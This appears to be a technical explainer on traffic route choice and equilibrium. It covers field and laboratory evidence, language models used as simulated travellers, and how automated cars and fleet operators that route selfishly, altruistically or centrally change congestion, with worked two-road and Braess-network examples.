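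To estimate regret, Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes, went to the same school and used the same type of transport. A student's regret was how much longer they took than the fastest student in their group that day. The median regret, excluding the fastest students, whose regret is zero by definition, was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, for trips averaging 29 minutes.

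These figures are hard to translate into distance from equilibrium. The fastest student may have taken the same route as everybody else and hit more green lights, which makes regret look too large. Regret can also look too small, because a better route that nobody in the group used is not counted. The researchers also report, as a sign of consistency, that the same student was always the fastest in about half of the groups they could observe on several days. But many groups had only two members, and over two days chance alone would produce that result in half of such groups.

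To measure efficiency, the researchers divided recorded travel times by Google's estimates for nearly empty roads. The overall ratio was 1.34. Since no traffic pattern can be faster than empty roads, this is also an upper limit on the price of anarchy, well below the theoretical worst case of 2.15 for steep travel-time curves. However, including bus and metro users lowers the ratio. For car trips alone it was 1.86, which is a much looser limit.

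An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. The lower number compares recorded trips with Google's fastest route in heavy traffic, so it is closer to the relative gap of a traffic assignment than to a price of anarchy. For car trips this ratio was 1.40. Taken literally, this means students' car trips took 40% longer than the best available route, which is far from user equilibrium. Stops on the way, or errors in detecting where a trip began and ended, may explain some of the difference. The study is good evidence that people repeat their routes, but it only weakly supports the claim that those routes are the fastest.

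### Estimating a learning rule from traffic data

If researchers can see which routes people took and how long each route needed, they can work backward to the learning rule. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* does this for Horowitz's weighted-average rule, where the unknowns are the weight m on today's times and the error spread s:

1. Pick trial values of m and s.
2. From the recorded travel times, calculate how drivers with those values would rate each route every day.
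3. Convert the ratings into probabilities with the logit formula, and multiply together the probabilities of the choices people actually made.
4. Combine the result with a prior judgement of which values are plausible, and repeat for many trial values.

The result is a probability distribution for m and s, which shows how uncertain the estimates are. The method works only if travel times change. If every route always took exactly as long as drivers expected, any value of m would fit equally well, so we cannot use data from a network that has settled completely to estimate how its drivers learned.

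The study applied the method to vehicle tracks recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan, during the evening peak from March to May 2022. It used three origin–destination pairs with clearly different routes. For one pair, commuters leaving the hospital area could take a highway, which averaged 11.0 minutes, or local roads, which averaged 11.9. The estimate of m was 0.024, so the weight of a driver's old beliefs would halve in about 29 working days. The estimate of s works out to about 2.6 minutes.

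If drivers in the running example learned this way, they would remove about 9% of any deviation from equilibrium each day and would never overshoot. Oscillations would require an m above roughly 0.53. Such slow learning matters to anyone evaluating a change, because ten days after a new toll or a new group of automated cars appeared, about 39% of the adjustment would still be to come.

These numbers rest on little data, an average of three observed trips a day on the highway and the local route combined. The probability that learning is above the paper's threshold for negligible is 83%. The tracks were also anonymous, so drivers could not be followed from day to day. Daily counts are enough to estimate m and s if all drivers are alike, but they tend to hide differences between drivers.

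A good fit doesn't show that people learn by the fitted rule, either. A weighted average fitted to artificial data generated with Smith's pairwise switching still predicted later traffic reasonably well, given enough days. A failure to fit can be more informative. In a laboratory network with one unreliable road, the rule described people's choices well when they had to commit to a route at the start, but badly when they could see the state of that road on the way and change course.

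### Language models as simulated travellers

Some researchers have replaced human subjects with large language models, which are cheaper and can generate written explanations of their choices. The evidence so far mostly suggests that a population of these models does not behave like a population of people in congested networks, where it matters that different travellers do different things.

Ezaki and colleagues put 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in the two-road game that their human subjects played. When each agent saw only its own past trips, nearly all of them changed roads every day, and the mean trip took 96 minutes. The mean was 71 minutes when agents saw yesterday's times for both roads, and 64 when they got a tip naming the emptier road. Adding a warning that others might follow the tip raised the mean to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road.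 At a split of 47 to 3, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. In groups of 20, matched to the human groups, the agents averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 with the tip and warning, while people averaged about 62 in both cases.

The agents differed from people mainly in being more alike. They varied in how often they took the emptier road about as much as chance would produce, while people varied roughly three times as much. Other models also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they didn't lock onto one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced the problem, but a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, locked onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

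People adapted when they shared the roads with these agents. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, all receiving the tip and warning, the people took the recommended road 91% of the time. Their travel times averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. The people had been told that some players were AI-controlled but not how many, and they guessed the number poorly. They probably learned from their travel times that one road was usually empty.

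Results also depend on how the researcher describes earlier rounds to the model. Goodyear and colleagues tested eight descriptions in the Braess experiment with 18 GPT-4o agents. The average number of agents on the bridge route ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, compared with 14.8 for people. Short summaries that told agents how much they could have saved brought them closest to equilibrium, closer than people came. Multiplicative weights, which needs no language model, put an average of 13.9 on the bridge, nearer to the human average than most of the descriptions did.

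Some reports are more favourable. *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (2024) found that its simulated travellers reproduced some patterns of human switching that standard models miss, and that they performed about as well as logit and reinforcement-learning models on a larger network. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) had 3,000 simulated travellers choose among routes that all averaged 30 minutes but differed in risk. This tested attitudes to risk, but not the feedback between travellers that causes the problem described above.

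*Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* compares people and programs by fitting the same learning rule to all of them. In an experiment with four successive road choices per trip, GPT-4o gave more weight to recent experience than people did, and GPT-3.5 gave less. The data did not show whether reinforcement-learning agents gave it more or less weight than people did. One version of a language model could therefore behave like human drivers while the next does not. For now, a simple learning rule with parameters estimated from people is the safer choice for forecasting.

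### Which equilibrium to use, and how far a small group can represent a city

The user equilibrium is a good first prediction of the average split between routes. Laboratory groups came within about 2% of it on the busier road, whether or not they saw the travel times on both roads. The Braess experiment shows that the average can fall short when the equilibrium requires everybody to take the same route, because any driver who makes a mistake or tries another route then lowers that route's share.

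The stochastic user equilibrium's extra parameter, s, is useful when a time difference persists between two well-used routes. There are hints of this in Qi and colleagues' data, where the busier of two unequal roads was faster by 2% to 4% in all four designs. The model predicts this, although a preference for the larger road could also explain it. In Bonn the difference was practically zero, so a modeller who uses s should estimate it from local data.

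Neither equilibrium describes traffic on a single day. To assess reliability, such as how often traffic will exceed a road's capacity, the modeller needs a probability distribution of traffic. The distribution that results when drivers switch routes independently around the equilibrium fits the laboratory data better than the symmetric mixed equilibrium does.

Random fluctuations become a smaller share of traffic as the population grows, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Qi and colleagues found the same in simulations of their model. If 18 people produce a standard deviation of 1.7, or 9% of all traffic, then 18,000 people with the same habits would produce one of about 54, or 0.3%, so the 3% time loss in Bonn would almost disappear. This holds only while people choose independently. Rain, accidents or a shared forecast influence many drivers' choices at once, and these effects do not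 average out in a larger city.

Learning speed is harder to carry over from the laboratory to real roads. Participants in a Bonn session made 200 commutes in an hour and a half, choosing between two roads with immediate feedback and no penalty for trying the other one. The Ann Arbor drivers appear to have needed weeks to revise their beliefs. Laboratory groups of about 20 are therefore a fair guide to the split between routes that commuters approach, but the number of days they take to approach it has to come from field data.

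## Recalculating the equilibrium when automated cars choose routes one by one

A modeller who has calculated the equilibrium for human drivers can add automated cars with little extra work, as long as each car chooses its own route. A single car has a negligible effect on traffic, so Wardrop's condition still applies. But automated cars may have a different goal from human drivers, so the condition has to hold for each group separately.

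### One cost for each group

Let y be the fraction of human drivers on route A and z the fraction of automated cars on it. The total share on A is then x = (1 − α)y + αz. The calculation has five steps:

1. Write each road's travel time as a function of its traffic. If automated cars need less space, count each one as a fraction of an ordinary car.
2. Write the cost that each group minimises. For humans this is travel time, perhaps with perception errors. For automated cars it is travel time plus w times the external delay.
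3. Require that no route open to a group costs that group less than the routes it uses. If humans make errors, require instead that their route shares match the logit formula.
4. Solve both conditions together, because each group's costs depend on where the other group drives.
5. Repeat the calculation with α = 0 and compare.

Step 4 is easy with two routes. In the running example, humans who make no errors are indifferent between the roads only at x = 2/3, and automated cars with w = 1 only at x = 1/2. The two groups can't both be indifferent, so at least one of them uses only one road, and the modeller can try the possibilities in turn.

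For larger networks, Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, hold the automated cars' routes fixed and solve for the human drivers' routes, then do the reverse, and repeat until neither group's routes change. Each step is an ordinary traffic assignment problem. The method converged in every case they tried, but they have no proof that it always does.

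### Automated cars that seek their own fastest route

If automated cars are selfish (w = 0) and humans make no errors, x stays at 2/3 whatever the automated share, but the mix of automated and human-driven cars on each road can vary. At α = 0.1, the fraction of humans on A could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.74, depending on which road the automated cars take. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) cites the general theorem that if all types of vehicle take up the same capacity and travel times follow BPR-type curves, total demand alone determines the equilibrium traffic on each road.

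The result changes if humans misjudge travel times. With s = 5, A remains 2 minutes faster than B in the all-human network. A selfish automated car with exact information always takes A, so z = 1 and the modeller solves

x = (1 − α) / (1 + exp((30x − 20)/5)) + α

| Automated share α | Share on A | Automated cars' time | Humans' mean time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.599 | – | 22.80 | 22.80 |
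| 0.1 | 0.617 | 22.34 | 22.97 | 22.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.636 | 22.73 | 23.14 | 23.06 |
| 1/3 and above | 0.667 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |

The humans' errors had shortened the average trip by keeping some traffic off A, and automated cars remove this benefit. At α = 0.1, automated cars save almost half a minute compared with the all-human network, while the remaining humans' trips take 0.18 minutes longer. At α = 1/3, the two roads take equally long, so better information no longer saves any time.

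When more than about 22% of cars are automated, even the automated cars take longer than everyone did before any cars were replaced. Each driver still saves time by switching up to α = 1/3, because an automated car is always faster than the average human driver on the same day. Comparing the two groups' travel times on one day would therefore show a benefit from automation even as travel times rose for everyone.

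In a network where errors lengthen the average trip, the same replacement shortens it. In the earlier example with 30 vehicles, humans with s = 5 overuse the congestible road, and the mean trip takes 51.3 minutes. Selfish automated cars would all take the other road, and once they made up two thirds of traffic, every trip would take 50 minutes.

### Automated cars that minimise everyone's travel time

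Researchers call cars with w = 1 altruistic. In the running example, they take B whenever x is above 1/2, because B then has the lower marginal cost. The results below assume that humans make no errors.

| Automated share α | Share on A | Humans' time | Automated cars' mean time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 23.33 | – | 23.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
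| 0.4 | 0.600 | 22.00 | 24.00 | 22.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 20.00 | 25.00 | 22.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 20.00 | 23.33 | 22.50 |
| 1 | 0.500 | – | 22.50 | 22.50 |

Until α reaches 1/3, the amount of traffic on each road stays the same. Whenever an automated car leaves A, the road becomes slightly faster, and a human from B takes its place. At α = 1/3, all the humans are on A, so none remain on B to replace the automated cars that leave. Raising α further therefore reduces traffic on A, until the network reaches the system optimum at α = 1/2, with traffic split evenly between the roads. Above 1/2, some automated cars return to A to keep the split even.

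At α = 0.4, human drivers' trips are 1.33 minutes shorter than in the all-human network, while automated cars' trips are 0.67 minutes longer, so the humans' combined time savings exceed the network's net savings. An owner who could switch their car to selfish routing would save 2 minutes a trip. The arrangement therefore depends on owners being unable or unwilling to switch.

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, find a similar pattern in a model of lane choice where a highway's entrance and exit ramps lie close together. As the share of automated cars grows, total delay stays constant over some ranges and falls only at certain thresholds. In the model, one controller chooses lanes for the automated cars and anticipates how human drivers will react.

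The flat stretch in the running example depends on humans noticing even the smallest time difference. With s = 5, they fill only part of the space left on A, so replacing 10% of human drivers with altruistic cars lowers the share on A from 59.9% to 57.3% and the mean trip from 22.80 to 22.66 minutes. A pilot with few automated cars could therefore have no effect or a useful one, depending on how precisely the other drivers compare routes.

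### Automated cars that take up less road

To include the capacity that automated cars add by following other vehicles at shorter distances, let Q_H be a road's capacity when all cars have human drivers and Q_A its capacity when all are automated. Mehr and Horowitz use this version of the BPR formula, where q_H and q_A are the numbers of human-driven and automated cars per hour:

t = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (q_H/Q_H + q_A/Q_A)⁴)

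An automated car then counts as Q_H/Q_A of an ordinary one. This formula assumes that automated cars can follow any vehicle closely. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, also consider automated cars that can follow closely only behind another automated car. If vehicles are in random order and a share α of them are automated, only a fraction α² of all vehicles can then save space.

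The difference is large while automated cars are rare. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2017) puts the headway outside a platoon at about 2.5 times the headway inside one. If the road space per car shrinks in the same proportion, a 10% automated share raises capacity by 6% when automated cars can follow any car closely, but by only 0.6% when they can closely follow only other automated cars. At a 50% share, the gains are 43% and 18%.

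Suppose an automated car counts as 0.8 of an ordinary one on both roads of the running example, and every car takes the route that is quickest for itself. The network then behaves as if it had fewer cars, and every trip takes 22.67 minutes when half the cars are automated (α = 0.5) and 22 minutes when all of them are (α = 1). Mehr and Horowitz proved that total delay never rises with the automated share if there is one origin and one destination and automated cars increase capacity by the same proportion on every road.

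If the gain applies only on A, there is more than one equilibrium. In one equilibrium at α = 0.3, all the automated cars and 58% of the human drivers use A, and every trip takes 22.93 minutes. In another, all the automated cars use B, where they save no space, and every trip takes 23.33 minutes. A modeller who reports a single travel time for this case is implicitly assuming which cars use which road.

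In a Braess network, automated cars can lengthen everyone's trip if they increase capacity more on some roads than on others. Suppose six units of traffic travel through a north or a south junction. Each route has one road that takes 10 minutes per unit of traffic and another that takes 50 minutes plus one per unit. A narrow cross-link between the junctions takes 10 minutes plus 20 per unit of human-driven traffic. An automated car counts as half a car on the cross-link and as a full car everywhere else. With no automated cars, every trip takes 85.3 minutes. If a tenth of the traffic becomes automated and uses the cross-link, the link has room for more cars, so more traffic takes the route that combines both 10-minute-per-unit roads. Every trip then takes 86.4 minutes.

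Mehr and Horowitz report a larger increase in a network of this kind, where total delay rises from 504.3 to 518.6 when a tenth of traffic is automated. In another of their examples, every road gains capacity, but in unequal proportions, and total delay is higher when all cars are automated than when none are.

Even with equal gains, automation can increase total delay when drivers have different origins and destinations. Mehr and Horowitz illustrate this with three towns, A, B and C, where only the drivers going from A to B have automated cars. Suppose 17 units of traffic go from A to B, 90 from B to C, and 20 from A to C, either directly or through B. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take one minute per unit of traffic, the direct road takes 90 minutes plus one per unit, and an automated car counts as a quarter of an ordinary one. Automation cuts the time from A to B from 18 minutes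 to 9.5. More of the drivers going from A to C then travel through B, which lengthens the trip from B to C from 91 minutes to 95.25. Because most of the traffic makes that trip, total delay rises by 1.4%.

Mehr and Horowitz prove that the increase in total delay is limited when the gains are proportionally equal on all roads. If travel times are linear, total delay can't exceed 4/3 of its level without automated cars, no matter how the automated cars are distributed among the trips.

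Lazar and colleagues instead study the gap between selfish routing and the system optimum, and show that it can be arbitrarily large when some cars take up less road. Suppose 90% of cars are automated. One road always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes when all the human drivers are on it, and automated cars add no delay there. If everyone is selfish, all cars take the second road and the trip takes 60 minutes. At the optimum, the human drivers take the first road and the automated cars cross the second in zero minutes, so the mean travel time is 6 minutes.

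An all-human population would also have needed 60 minutes, so the automated cars did not make traffic worse, but selfish routing wastes nearly all of their benefit. The example is extreme because its automated cars need no space. For linear travel times, *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* gives an upper bound of 4/(4 − k) on the ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the optimum, where k is the largest ratio between the two car types' effects on any road and must be below 4. At k = 2.5 the bound is 2.67, twice the bound of 4/3 for identical cars.

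### When altruistic cars help, harm or change nothing

Altruistic cars do no harm in the two-route example. Yi and Wei study their effects in general networks, where human drivers seek their fastest route and automated cars have w = 1. An equilibrium exists if travel times vary smoothly with traffic and never fall as traffic increases.

The total traffic on each road is also unique if every travel time has the form b + kfⁿ, as in the BPR formula, where f is the road's traffic, k is positive and n is the same for all roads. This is because, when traffic on a road changes, the external delay changes by n times as much as the travel time. The number of automated cars on each road may still be undetermined, as in the selfish case.

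For travel times of this form, automated cars have no effect if all routes take equally long when empty. Each route's external delay is then n times the amount by which its travel time exceeds its empty travel time, so humans and automated cars rank the routes identically. In such a network, the user equilibrium is already the system optimum.

Automated cars cannot raise total delay if no route has more humans on it than before the replacement. In that case, the automated cars could restore the old traffic pattern. They choose routes that minimise total delay given where the humans are, so total delay can be no higher than it was under the old pattern. Yi and Wei prove that this condition always holds for parallel roads, and for several sets of parallel roads one after another. The running example satisfies it at every α.

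Their test for harm applies to linear travel times and a small automated share. It covers cases in which the route with the lowest marginal cost is one that no human uses, because it is too slow. (There are also technical conditions, which hold if each used route has at least one road of its own.) The modeller adds two numbers:

- the extra time that an automated car needs on the unused route, compared with the humans' travel time
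- the rate at which the humans' travel time changes as α grows, which is negative if they benefit

If the sum is positive, the first automated cars increase total delay.

Yi and Wei show this on a Braess network that carries one unit of traffic and has an extra road directly from start to end.

| Road | Travel time with traffic f |
|---|---|
| Start to north junction | 1 + 10f |
| North junction to end | 8 + 5f |
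| Start to south junction | 7 + 2f |
| South junction to end | 1 + 5f |
| North junction to south junction | 1 + 3f |
| Start to end, first version | 11 + 7f |
| Start to end, second version | 18.3 + f |

In the first version, total delay falls overall as the automated share grows, with some flat stretches. In the second, it rises until α reaches about 0.05.

Solving the second version for human drivers shows why. Every trip takes 13.89 units of time, and nobody takes the direct road, which would take 18.3. But the direct road has the lowest marginal cost, at 18.3, compared with 18.8 on the northern route, 19.8 on the southern one and 24.8 on the route over the cross-link. The first automated cars therefore take the direct road, where each needs 4.41 units longer than a human. The humans' travel time falls at a rate of 4.38 per unit of α, so total delay rises at a rate of 0.03.

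An automated car calculates how its choice would affect current traffic, and by that measure the direct road is best. Human drivers then change their routes in response. For every five cars that move to the direct road, about one more car takes the cross-link, the route where each car delays others most. At the system optimum, no car would use the direct road.

In this example, the mean trip lengthens by only 0.1%, from 13.892 to about 13.905 units, before automated cars begin to use the northern route as well. At full automation, the mean is 12.97. The initial rise also requires the direct road's empty travel time to be between about 18.27 and 18.78. If it were lower, the first automated cars to take that road would shorten the mean trip despite their own longer trips, and if it were higher, they would not take it.

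### Rules that ignore the network

Much larger losses are possible in other networks. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) studies tolls, but the mathematics is the same, because a toll equal to the external delay affects a driver who gives the toll full weight in the same way that w = 1 affects an automated car.

In their example, 2 units of traffic use a Braess network. Its two congestible roads each take 1 minute per unit of traffic on them, the other two always take 1 minute, and the cross-link takes no time. A separate road from start to end always takes 3 minutes. Without tolls, half the traffic goes through each junction, and every trip takes 2 minutes.

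Now suppose half of the traffic responds to tolls or consists of altruistic cars. These cars move to the separate road to avoid delaying the others. The selfish drivers then all take the route over the cross-link, so both congestible roads stay as busy as before. The selfish drivers still need 2 minutes, the cars that moved need 3, and total delay rises from 4 to 5.

Brown and Marden study rules that set each road's toll using only that road's own travel-time curve and traffic. They prove that if drivers differ enough in how they respond to tolls, any such rule that improves the worst-case ratio to the optimum must increase total delay on some network.

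The proof begins with networks where selfish drivers already produce the optimum. A rule that never increases total delay must leave traffic on these networks unchanged, so the toll on each road must be a fixed multiple of the road's travel time plus a fixed multiple of its external delay. If the second multiple is zero, the toll scales up all travel times equally, so nobody changes routes. If it is positive, Brown and Marden can adjust the numbers in the Braess example so that the toll increases total delay.

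This matters for automated cars because adding w times the external delay is a rule of this kind, and automated cars and humans sharing the roads respond unequally. The theorem doesn't imply that harm is common. Most cities have maps of their roads, and the theorem also leaves open what a rule that used knowledge of the whole network could achieve.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculates how bad the outcome can get if some routes are open only to one group. The networks in question are series-parallel, meaning that one can build them by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. If travel times are polynomials of degree at most p, total delay can reach this multiple of its all-selfish level:

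1 + p × (the smaller of α and 1 − α)

The worst case is an even mix of selfish and altruistic cars. For linear travel times, the multiple is then 1.5, which exceeds the 4/3 bound for complete selfishness. With the BPR formula's exponent of 4, the multiple is 3.

A network of three parallel roads can bring the ratio close to 1.5. Suppose half of the cars are automated, and a road open to all cars takes 40 minutes times the share of traffic on it. Humans can also use a second road that always takes 20 minutes, and automated cars a third that always takes 39. If all cars are selfish, the automated cars take the shared road, the humans take the 20-minute road, and every trip takes 20 minutes. If the automated cars are altruistic, each one counts the delay it causes others as well as its own travel time. On the shared road these total 40 minutes, so an automated car moves to the 39-minute road.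 A human takes its place, which keeps the total at 40, so the next automated car leaves too. In the end the humans still need 20 minutes, the automated cars need 39, and the mean has risen from 20 to 29.5 minutes, a ratio of 1.475.

The same refilling happens in the running example, but it does no harm there because the humans come from the road that the automated cars move to. Hill and Brown (2024) show in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that even a small group of altruistic cars is guaranteed not to make congestion worse if all routes are open to everyone and the network is series-parallel, with no parts that reproduce Braess's paradox.

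### Partial altruism on parallel roads

On parallel roads that are open to everyone, counting external delay never increases total delay, provided that no car gives it more than its full weight. Brown and Marden also calculate how much partial weights achieve. If every vehicle gives external delay a weight of at least β, and none gives it more than 1, the worst-case ratio to the optimum for linear travel times is

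4 / ((1 + β)(3 − β))

The ratio falls from 4/3 at β = 0 to 1.07 at β = 1/2 and 1 at β = 1, so half the full weight removes four fifths of the worst-case loss. For travel times that rise with the fourth power of traffic, the same weight lowers the ratio from 2.15 to 1.13. In the running example, if every car had w = 0.5, x would be 0.556 and the mean trip would take 22.59 minutes, which is 89% of the possible saving.

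These figures hold only if every driver has at least the stated weight. If humans give external delay no weight, β is zero and the formula's bound is 4/3. In the running example with selfish humans, the automated cars' weight makes no difference below α = 1/3, because even cars with w = 0.1 would all choose B at x = 2/3, and humans would take their places on A. At higher shares, the weight determines how much improvement is possible.

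*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives a bound that does depend on the share of altruists. It applies to a finite number of players who each choose one of several parallel roads with linear delays. If a share α of them is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the total at equilibrium is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α) times the optimum. The bound falls from 1.33 at α = 0 to 1.2 at α = 1/2. It falls even at shares where traffic in the running example doesn't change, because it describes the worst network, not a typical one.

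A little altruism can achieve far more on roads that jam. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) models parallel roads that run at full speed up to a maximum flow and lose throughput once too many cars are on them. In its Los Angeles example, a canyon road takes 25 minutes when it flows freely, and a freeway takes 30. If the canyon road can't carry all the traffic, selfish drivers crowd onto it until it also takes 30 minutes. But if enough passengers of automated cars accept trips up to 20% longer than the fastest route, perhaps in exchange for a lower fare, their cars can take the freeway and keep the canyon road flowing, so everyone on it needs only 25 minutes.

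Bıyık and colleagues prove that in such networks, even arbitrarily small altruism can reduce total delay by an unlimited factor. In their traffic simulation, average delay was four times as high in the worst selfish equilibrium as in the best altruistic one. Moving from the worst to the best selfish equilibrium halved the delay, and altruism halved it again. A planner could in principle achieve the first halving without any altruistic cars. The researchers calculate the best equilibria but leave open how to bring traffic to them.

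## Calculating the outcome when one operator routes a fleet

An operator that routes thousands of cars can't treat traffic as given, the way a car choosing its own route can, because each car the operator adds to a road slows the fleet cars already there. Even an operator with no interest in other drivers therefore takes into account the delay that its own cars cause each other.

### The operator's condition

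Suppose the operator wants to minimise its fleet's total travel time. It and the human drivers choose simultaneously, so each side takes the other's routes as fixed. An extra fleet car on a road costs the operator that car's own travel time, plus the time it adds to the trips of the other fleet cars there:

travel time + (fleet's own traffic on the road) × (slope of the travel-time curve)

The operator adds up these costs over the roads in each route. If one route had a lower total cost than another that the fleet uses, the operator could save time by moving cars to the lower-cost route. At equilibrium, all routes the fleet uses therefore have the same cost, and no other route has a lower one. Human drivers still follow Wardrop's condition.

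The second term is close to zero for a tiny fleet, so the operator looks for the fastest route. If the fleet includes every car, the formula gives the full marginal cost, and the operator chooses the system optimum.

Parallel roads have exactly one equilibrium if travel times rise with traffic in a straight line or an upward-bending curve, as Wan (2012) notes in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*. General networks need stricter conditions for this. The conditions in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (Toso, Parise and colleagues, 2024) cover travel-time polynomials up to the third degree, but not the BPR formula, which has a fourth power.

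### A fleet in the running example

As before, z is the fraction of automated cars on A, so the fleet's traffic is αz on A and α(1 − z) on B. The slopes are 20 on A and 10 on B, and the operator's condition is

10 + 20x + 20αz = 20 + 10(1 − x) + 10α(1 − z)

As long as humans use both roads, the travel times are equal and x = 2/3. The condition then reduces to 20z = 10(1 − z), so the operator sends a third of its cars to A and two thirds to B. As with altruistic cars, humans switch from B to A and fill the space the operator leaves there, so total traffic on each road stays the same.

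This continues until no humans are left on B. The fleet's traffic there is 2α/3, and B carries a third of all traffic, so the limit is α = 1/2. Above it, all humans are on A, and the fleet's traffic on A is x − (1 − α). Putting this into the condition gives

x = (50 − 20α)/60

| Automated share α | Share on A | Humans' time | Fleet's mean time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 23.33 | – | 23.33 |
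| 0.5 | 0.667 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.633 | 22.67 | 23.28 | 23.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.583 | 21.67 | 23.06 | 22.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.533 | 20.67 | 22.74 | 22.53 |
| 1 | 0.500 | – | 22.50 | 22.50 |

Individual altruistic cars began to shorten trips at α = 1/3 and reached the optimum at 1/2. An operator that minimised everyone's travel time would do the same because, as Yi and Wei point out, central and individual altruistic routing are equivalent. The self-interested operator needs a larger fleet because it ignores the delay its cars cause humans. At α = 0.75, an extra car on A adds a total of 11.67 minutes to other trips, but only 6.67 of those minutes are added to the fleet's own trips.

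Human drivers save more time than the fleet's cars do. At α = 0.75, they save 1.67 minutes compared with the all-human network, while the fleet's cars save 0.28 minutes on average. Wan proved that this holds generally on parallel roads. Once a fleet is large enough to change traffic, everyone's average trip is shorter than without it, but human drivers have the shortest trips. As the fleet grows, both groups' times keep falling.

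Toso and colleagues suggest that operators would accept slower trips for some customers in order to attract people with a lower average travel time. This argument has a weakness on parallel roads, where a passenger who left the fleet at α = 0.75 and drove alone would save 1.39 minutes on average. Nobody would therefore have a reason to join for a faster trip.

### How large a fleet must be to matter

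The threshold of 1/2 is specific to these two roads. For parallel roads in general, Wan's formula has three steps:

1. For each road in use at the all-human equilibrium, multiply its traffic by its slope.
2. For each unused road, take its travel time when empty minus the equilibrium travel time.
3. Multiply the smallest of these numbers by the sum of 1/slope over the roads in use.

In the running example, step 1 gives 13.33 for A and 3.33 for B, so the threshold is 3.33 × (1/20 + 1/10) = 0.5. With a third road, C, that took 24 minutes when empty, step 2 would give 0.67 and the threshold would fall to 0.1. Human drivers would not use C, but an operator with more than a tenth of the traffic would send some cars there to relieve the other roads.

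The threshold can also exist in networks with more complicated layouts. Toso and colleagues prove that if humans use every route that a fleet uses, neither that fleet nor any smaller one changes total traffic on any road. In the proof, they reassign some of the fleet's cars to human drivers without changing the cars' routes, then show that nobody wants to switch. They also prove that on parallel roads, total delay never rises as the fleet grows. They found the same in one simulated network with seven roads, but nobody has established whether it holds for all networks with a single origin and destination. Earlier work by Battifarano and Qian showed that it can fail in networks with several origins and destinations.

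The guarantee that a fleet on parallel roads does no harm depends on humans always finding the fastest route. With human errors at s = 5, A is 2 minutes faster than B in the all-human network, so a small fleet mostly takes A. At α = 0.1, the operator sends 88% of its cars there, and the mean trip lengthens from 22.80 to 22.87 minutes. At α = 0.5, the operator splits its cars almost evenly, and the mean falls to 22.67 minutes.

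### When the operator commits first

An operator might instead choose its routes first, knowing how drivers will respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the operator as leader and the drivers as followers. To evaluate a plan, the modeller fixes the fleet's routes, calculates the user equilibrium of the remaining drivers with the fleet's cars already on the roads, and adds up the travel times that matter to the operator.

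In the running example, a self-interested operator gains nothing by going first. As long as humans use both roads, every trip takes 23.33 minutes. The operator can change that only by putting more than a third of all traffic on B. If its fleet is less than half the traffic, doing so would add more time to its trips on B than it saved on A. If its fleet is larger, all humans use A whether or not the operator goes first.

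Going first is more useful to an operator that wants to minimise everyone's travel time. Such an operator can always give its cars the routes they would have taken as ordinary drivers, and the humans would then have no reason to change theirs. It therefore never has to increase total delay, whereas individual altruistic cars did increase it in some of the Braess networks.

An operator that wants to slow human drivers down may have no simultaneous equilibrium, because it sends its cars where the drivers are and the drivers switch routes to avoid them. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) gives an example with two routes. If the operator commits first, its best strategy is to pick one of the two routes at random and send the whole fleet there, which makes travel times swing widely.

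### The smallest fleet that can enforce the system optimum

At the system optimum of the running example, half the traffic uses A, which takes 20 minutes, and half uses B, which takes 25. Human drivers will only choose A, so the operator must control the half that uses B.

Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2017), in *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents*, extend this reasoning to whole cities:

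1. Calculate the system optimum and its travel times.
2. For each origin and destination, find the routes that are both fastest and lowest in marginal cost at those times. Humans accept only the fastest routes, and the optimum uses only those with the lowest marginal cost.
3. Assign as many human drivers as possible to these routes without exceeding the optimal traffic on any road.
4. The operator must control everyone else.

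Step 3 is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even for large networks. The researchers applied the method to six standard test networks, using BPR travel times.

| Network | Roads | Smallest controlled share | Saving in total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 19.7% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 19.8% | 1.8% |
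| Chicago, simplified | 2,950 | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 49.6% | 3.4% |
| Chicago, regional | 39,018 | 53.3% | 5.1% |

The required share tends to be higher in larger networks. Sharon and colleagues think this is because the optimum uses more routes as networks grow, while the number of routes that humans would accept grows more slowly. The two Chicago models have similar numbers of trips, but the detailed one requires almost twice the share. Some of the low figures may therefore result from coarse maps rather than from cities that are easy to control.

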